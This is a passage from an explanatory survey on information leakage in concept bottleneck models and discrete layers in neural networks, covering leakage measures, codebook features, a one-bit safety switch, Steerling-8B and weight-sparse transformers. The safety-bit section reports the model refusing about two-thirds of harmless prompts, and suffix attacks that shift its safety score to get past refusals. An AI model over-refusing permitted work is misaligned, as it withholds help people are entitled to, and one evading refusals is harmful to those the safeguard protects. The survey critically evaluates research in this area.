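Leakage is the number of bits that the predicted concepts reveal about the answer to someone who already knows those concepts' true values. In the earlier task with two known concepts and one missing, the known concepts determine the answer half the time and otherwise leave two equally likely answers, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average. If the predicted concepts also reveal the answer in the other half of cases, the leakage is 0.5 bits.

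Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses, so it depends on how good the classifiers are. If the second classifier fails to learn a pattern that the model's head can use, the estimate will be too low.

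Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they varied the amount of extra information entering the predicted concepts across 30 levels. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage, and the researchers attribute these to noise and limitations of the estimator. The measure also behaved as they expected in a first test on jointly trained soft models, but they did not test it on real datasets.

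### Why accurate concepts do not make a bottleneck

The concept loss rewards a model if each concept can be read from its value, but does not penalise anything else the value contains. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, in the worst case, a value could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each concept value and gives the value a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for yes and −3 for no. If m is the value before noise, the extra penalty is:

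γ × (m − target)²/2

An ordinary concept loss is almost the same for a score of 7 as for a score of 10, so the model can use the difference to carry information. The new penalty, with strength γ, pulls both scores back towards 3. The noise hides the small deviations that remain, but changes the sign of a value at its target only about 0.13% of the time.

This penalty also gives a guarantee that the usual concept loss lacks. Its average, before multiplying by γ, is an upper limit on the information that a noisy value carries about the input beyond the true concept. If every value is 0.5 from its target, the limit is 0.125 nats, or about 0.18 bits, per value. But like other averages, this limit doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't apply if developers remove the noise.

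Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant features of each dataset out of the concept list, then measured how much information the concept values contained about them. The leakage columns show the percentage by which the values reduced uncertainty about these features, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary model | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
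|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed the measured leakage from the two simpler datasets, but hardly any of it from CIFAR-10. Task accuracy fell on all five datasets and collapsed on the two simpler ones, where the listed concepts contain little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because the ordinary model's high accuracy came from information that its concepts were not supposed to contain. Concept accuracy changed little, falling by at most half a percentage point on the three datasets of photographs.

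A low leakage figure does not rule out hidden information. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but task accuracy was 100%. The concepts alone allow an accuracy of only about 30%, so the values must have carried a lot of information about the answer itself. The leakage measure did not capture this information because it covers only the features left out of the concept list.

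### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage makes these models impractical. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate.

In an experiment on the bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of 112 concepts and compared an independently trained model with one that had 500 additional units for any other information. The model with the extra units identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, while the other identified 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well.

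Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks, and if the information about each listed concept stays in a known part of the model, so that a person can correct it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, training adds a loss equal to the model's task error when all the listed concepts have their true values. With enough weight on this loss, several leaky models that had responded poorly to corrections became more accurate when people corrected their concepts.

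The paper also compares how the two models use concepts by listing, for each bird species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's head. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, about as many as for two models that differed only in their random starting values (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures, and that claims to the contrary can't be tested until critics define interpretability.

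The weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because a list of the top five ignores the combined effect of the other inputs. Together, 500 inputs with a weight of 0.05 can outweigh five with a weight of 1. The accuracy figures suggest that the extra units matter a great deal. For at least a quarter of the birds, only the leaky model gave the right answer.

### The replies

Parisini and colleagues give an example of how leakage could be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes evidence of spread in the value for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade also erases that evidence. They argue that when the available concepts are not enough for a task, developers should consider the task unsuited to this approach.

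Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the concept list is incomplete. This is true if an explanation has to cover everything that determines the correct answer. But a hard model's answer, right or wrong, follows entirely from its listed concepts, so a person can recalculate it from them. A leaky model can give different answers for two inputs with the same listed concepts, for reasons the list doesn't show.

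A model can keep its accuracy without hiding the extra information in the concept values. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed one way in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). As Almudévar and colleagues describe it, the model rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. The same work allows a side channel, a separate route for information that the concept list does not cover. The 500 extra units in the bird experiment are also a side channel, so the gain in accuracy there does not show that the concept values need to be soft.

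An explicit channel makes the missing information easier to study because researchers can switch it off and count how many answers change. If ten in a hundred change, the hard concepts alone are enough to produce the other 90. But the channel's contents may still be unreadable, and Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can rely on the channel so heavily that it effectively bypasses the concepts.

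#### A test with unfamiliar robots

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaked information can replace a missing concept on unfamiliar inputs. Their models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types using body parts as concepts. The training data contained six kinds of foot, and the concept list covered only those, but 40% of the robots in the test data had other kinds.

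A concept embedding model, which can pass extra information to its head, was 85.8% accurate before any corrections, compared with 77.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model. Leakage therefore seems to have improved accuracy. But even with perfect corrections, none of the three designs that pass on extra information was more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%.

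The embeddings did contain the missing information. A classifier trained on robots with the new feet could read their foot shape from the embeddings with 99% accuracy, while classifiers trained on the familiar feet reached between 30% and 90%. The information was in a different form, so a head trained on familiar robots could not reliably use it. This limits what the bird experiment can show, because its additional units were not tested on features missing from the training data.

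Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a simple check for leakage, which rounds a model's predicted concept values to 0 or 1. Rounding does not change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information in the exact values. They used the check on models whose concepts had been chosen or labelled automatically. In one such case, correcting the concepts with the dataset's labels reduced a standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Across these models, rounding reduced accuracy by about as much as the corrections did. The models had been relying on the exact values, so replacing those values reduced accuracy even when the new labels were correct.

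### Outputs that moved away from 0 and 1

Soft values can also become less discrete as training continues. Gelbhart and Rubinstein (2020), in *Discrete Few-Shot Learning for Pan Privacy*, found an example while designing a system to recognise people without storing their biometric data. Their network turns an image into 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1, which the system rounds to 0 or 1. It stores only hashes (scrambled codes that are very hard to reverse) of selected bits. Changing even one bit produces an unrelated hash, so the rounded outputs for two images of the same person must match on every selected bit.

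Gelbhart and Rubinstein trained the network on handwritten characters and measured the average distance between its outputs and the nearest discrete values. Even without a penalty, this distance fell at first, reaching a minimum of 0.0053 after 243 training batches. They suggest that this happened because a sigmoid's gradient is very small when its output is near 0 or 1, so outputs that get there tend to stay.

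The distance then rose slowly for about 30 epochs of 100 batches each, although accuracy had already reached 91%. They interpret this as the network starting to use values further from 0 and 1. They did not measure the information in these values directly, but the rise would fit with leakage, since intermediate values can carry information that rounding would remove.

The size of the rise is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the average distance without a penalty falls from 0.21 at the start of training to 0.09 at the end. The minimum of 0.0053 may be an average of squared distances. If so, it corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.07, and the later rise was small. The strongest penalty tested reduced the final distance only from 0.09 to 0.06 and made the network less accurate.

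## Language models with discrete or concept layers

Developers of larger language models usually make only part of the network discrete, such as the output of certain layers or a single decision, and leave the rest continuous. How well the discrete part explains the model's behaviour depends on how much information reaches the output without passing through that part.

The tests below all come from the systems' own developers. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, is far bigger than the networks discussed so far but small compared with the leading language models.

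### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added vector quantisation to ordinary transformers and then trained them further. They placed codebooks after the attention heads, the feed-forward layers or both. Each codebook replaces an activation vector in three steps:

1. It compares the direction of the vector with that of every code in the codebook, ignoring length.
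2. It selects the k codes with the closest match.
3. It passes on the sum of those k codes instead of the original vector.

The layer selects codes by the same rule in training and at inference, so it doesn't need to be hardened after training. Each selected code is used at full strength, so the network can't encode information in a code's strength, as it can when a layer keeps its k largest activations.

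The number of codes active on each token can still be large. With 10,000 codes and k = 8, one codebook can pass on at most 91 bits per token. But the largest model has a codebook for every attention head, with 16 heads in each of its 24 layers. Each token therefore activates 3,072 codes, too many for a person to read as a list of concepts.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly in Wikipedia articles:

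| Model | Codebooks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | None | 50.52% |
| 410 million parameters | Attention, k = 64 | 48.44% |
| 410 million parameters | Attention, k = 8 | 46.68% |
| 410 million parameters | Feed-forward, k = 100 | 42.47% |
| 410 million parameters | Feed-forward, 16 smaller codebooks per layer, k = 64 | 48.46% |
| 160 million parameters | None | 46.75% |

Attention codebooks with k = 8 reduce accuracy about as much as using a model less than half the size. In a speed test, codebooks also halved the text generation speed of a model of this size.

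The k = 8 version has no codebooks on its feed-forward layers, so their continuous outputs bypass the discrete codes. But these layers process each position separately, so any information from earlier tokens must first pass through the attention codes.

#### Swapping the state of a machine

Tamkin and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states. Each state can lead to ten others. The transformers receive each state as two digits, so state 40 followed by state 59 becomes 4, 0, 5, 9.

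In a network with codebooks on both kinds of layer and k = 1, many codes corresponded to particular states. When one of these codes was active, the network was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron.

Replacing the code for the current state with the code for another state in all the relevant feed-forward layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing the code in only one feed-forward layer, or changing only the attention codes, had much less effect, so no single layer's code determined the prediction.

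This is good evidence that the codes had a causal role, but it comes from the paper's least accurate network on this task. Only 63.65% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.77% without codebooks. Increasing k to 128 raised this to 95.82%, but each codebook then used 128 codes at a time instead of one.

#### Steering the topic

In the 410-million-parameter model, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that stayed active through most of a passage and seemed to match its topic. They then switched these codes on while the model generated text. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the matching topic.

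| Topic | No steering | One code replaced per codebook | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes can change the topic, but the strongest results came from filling all eight places in a codebook with the same code. In normal use, the eight selected codes always differ from one another, so these results are weaker evidence of what the codes normally do.

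### A single safety bit

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) added one bit with a fixed meaning to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. A value of 1 means the request is safe to answer, and 0 means the model should refuse. They cite codebook features as an earlier way to control a model, but note that such methods learn their codes without labels.

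An encoder halfway through the model reads the whole prompt and computes a safety score. The bit is 1 if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. Training has two stages:

1. The encoder learns to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe while the original model stays fixed.
2. The upper layers learn to obey the bit. They see 9,000 ordinary prompts, each paired once with a helpful answer and a bit of 1, and once with a refusal and a bit of 0.

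In the second stage, Feng and colleagues set the bit themselves instead of using the encoder's score. At inference, the encoder sets one bit for the whole answer unless a user overrides it. The upper layers receive exactly 0 or 1 in both cases, so no information can leak through intermediate values.

The other bits in the discrete code are random at inference, so they can't carry information about the prompt, although Feng and colleagues describe them as carrying the content needed for the answer. The model still gives the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" whatever their values, so the content of the question must reach the upper layers through the continuous hidden state, which bypasses the code. That state could also carry information about whether a request is harmful.

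#### Does the bit govern behaviour?

Feng and colleagues tested the model on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones.

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the encoder | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit to 0 made the model refuse every request, but setting it to 1 did not guarantee an answer. With the bit at 1, the model still refused 39% of the unsafe prompts, about as many as the original model did. The original model's safety training probably caused these refusals.

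The bit can also be wrong. The encoder separated safe from unsafe prompts perfectly on test data similar to its training data, with average scores of about 17 and −14. On XSTest, the bit was still exactly 0 or 1, but it no longer reliably indicated whether a prompt was safe, and it led the model to refuse about two-thirds of the safe prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?" The safe and unsafe training prompts came from different datasets, so the encoder may have learned differences in style as well as in harmfulness.

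In tests with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the average success rate of attacks fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. The abstract gives a range of 0–0.7%, which matches only two of the three benchmarks. On the third, attacks that added text to the end of the prompt succeeded about 19–20% of the time, compared with 5.8% against a model trained on the same helpful answers but without the bit. Feng and colleagues suggest that the added text shifts the safety score.

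The low average is also less impressive because the model refuses so many harmless requests. Even when the bit allowed an answer, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 36.1% to 24.0%.

### A concept layer with eight billion parameters

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, which applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to a general language model. Just before its output layer, the model splits its hidden vector h into three parts:

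h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The first part uses 33,732 concepts with human-readable labels. Each concept has a learned vector, which the model multiplies by a value between 0 and 1. The second part works the same way but uses 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder is whatever the first two leave out.

For each token, the finished model keeps only the top 32 known and top 128 unknown concepts. The set of active concepts is therefore discrete, but their values are continuous, and the part of the representation that the concepts don't capture bypasses them.

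Training encourages the model to use the concepts as intended but does not force it to. One loss rewards the model for detecting labelled concepts in a passage. Another trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model relies on it less. To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first replaces the predicted known concepts with the true labels, then gradually stops doing so.

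#### What the company claims

The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Guide Labs therefore calls the model "inherently interpretable", but says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

The company reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to Steerling-8B's predictions. In smaller models, this share rose with training compute. A language model rated how well each labelled concept matched the tokens it promoted most, giving an average score of 3.77 out of 5. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

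The 87.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute. It also counts contributions by size, regardless of sign. For example, if the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts get 10/11, or 91%, of the credit. But their contributions cancel out, so the final score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution.

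#### Are the labelled concepts causal?

In a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter argues that the loss used to align the model's activations with labelled concepts could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The commenter compares training with this loss to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of a tool meant to inspect it.

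Guide Labs gives a partial answer by separating two claims. The first is that changing a concept affects the output as its reported contribution predicts. The second is that the label fully describes what the concept contains. The company acknowledges that leakage could make the second claim false while the first remained true, but none of its four interpretability metrics measures leakage in a labelled concept.

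The first claim also has a problem. The remainder is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to the original vector h, as Guide Labs notes in an appendix. Suppose h gives a token a score of 4, with 3 from the concepts and 1 from the remainder. If the model had calculated concept values that contributed only 2, the remainder would have contributed 2 and the score would still be 4. The output of a normal inference pass therefore doesn't depend on the concept values. Changing a concept affects the output only if the remainder is held fixed.

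Training gives the concepts a larger role than this suggests. Dropping parts of the remainder and inserting true labels both prevent the concepts and remainder from adding up exactly to h, which encourages the model to put useful information into the concepts. Removing the remainder altogether forces every prediction through the concepts. When Guide Labs tried this in a model with about one billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%, and the company kept the remainder.

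Steering provides some causal evidence. Guide Labs added a chosen concept's vector to the model's hidden vectors, then had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Guide Labs then trained the model further, including short phases that taught it to respond to steering. The results are averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

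| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before further training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before further training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before further training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering introduced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it reduced quality. The concept vectors can therefore influence the text, but because steering changes h itself, this result doesn't show that the reported concept values explain what the model writes without steering. A more direct test would be to remove the remainder from the finished model and count how many predictions change.

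### Protecting symbols from language training

Training a discrete layer to match labels can also leave it with too few distinct values. Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, studied this in simulated worlds where an agent sees coloured objects and assigns each view one of 64 symbols. A scripted teacher, not a language model, named the objects.

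Fang first used Gumbel-softmax to choose the symbols and trained that choice with the gradient from the labels. The network used an average of only 2.2 symbols and collapsed in four of five runs. A code with two symbols is fully discrete but can carry only one bit, so checking for discreteness alone would not reveal the collapse.

Fang also tried five remedies, including a higher temperature, a lower learning rate and a reward for entropy. Four of them kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but none of the five exceeded 9.4% accuracy on the labels (chance was 2.8%).

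The solution has three parts:

1. A fixed random projection assigns the symbols, and the gradient from the labels can't change it or the network that feeds it.
2. A table counts how often each symbol occurs with each label, and the most frequent label becomes the symbol's meaning.
3. If several labels share a symbol, a clustering method splits it into more specific ones.

None of the 32 runs with this design collapsed, and the table gave the correct label in 79% to 100% of cases. Splitting, the third part of the design, mattered when there were many objects. With 36 objects, accuracy was 97.2% with splitting and 22.2% without it.

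Collapse is absent partly because training can't change the projection. Fang concludes that language gradients can't safely enter a discrete layer, however carefully developers tune the training. Six versions of one small experiment are not enough to support such a general claim. Tamkin and colleagues trained codebooks directly on language prediction and got useful codes, although many codes also went unused. In their finite-state-machine network, the last feed-forward codebook used only 247 of its 10,000 codes.

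Fang's symbols also have a limited role, because the network uses a continuous vector, not the symbol, to reconstruct what the agent sees and predict what will happen next. The table shows which object a symbol usually accompanies, but not what these predictions depend on.

### Sparse weights with continuous activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections between parts of a transformer discrete, rather than its activations. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

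The zeros are exact and remain at inference, so information can't pass through the missing connections. The remaining weights and the activations are still real numbers.

Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They searched for the smallest circuit that still performed each task well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely reduced the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

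One circuit, which selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string, has only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the result to detect a nested list. Nesting depth is therefore stored in the size of an activation rather than in a discrete state.

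Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that the model would misjudge nesting in long lists. If each opening bracket has a signal of 1 and every other token has 0, one opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, while two among 40 give only 0.05. A long nested list can therefore look less nested than a short flat one. The full model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The cause is the same dilution that Veličković and colleagues describe in attention over many items, and sparse weights don't prevent it.

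This correct prediction on new inputs is strong evidence that the explanation describes the model's real computation, even though the activations are continuous. But the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day. Only some parts of these circuits kept the same meaning across the training data.

The method also requires a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to scale it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect such models to match the most capable ones.

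*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains one weight at a time, because the same weight can have different effects in different circuits. The researchers found that they could individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, which they could not do for ordinary transformers.
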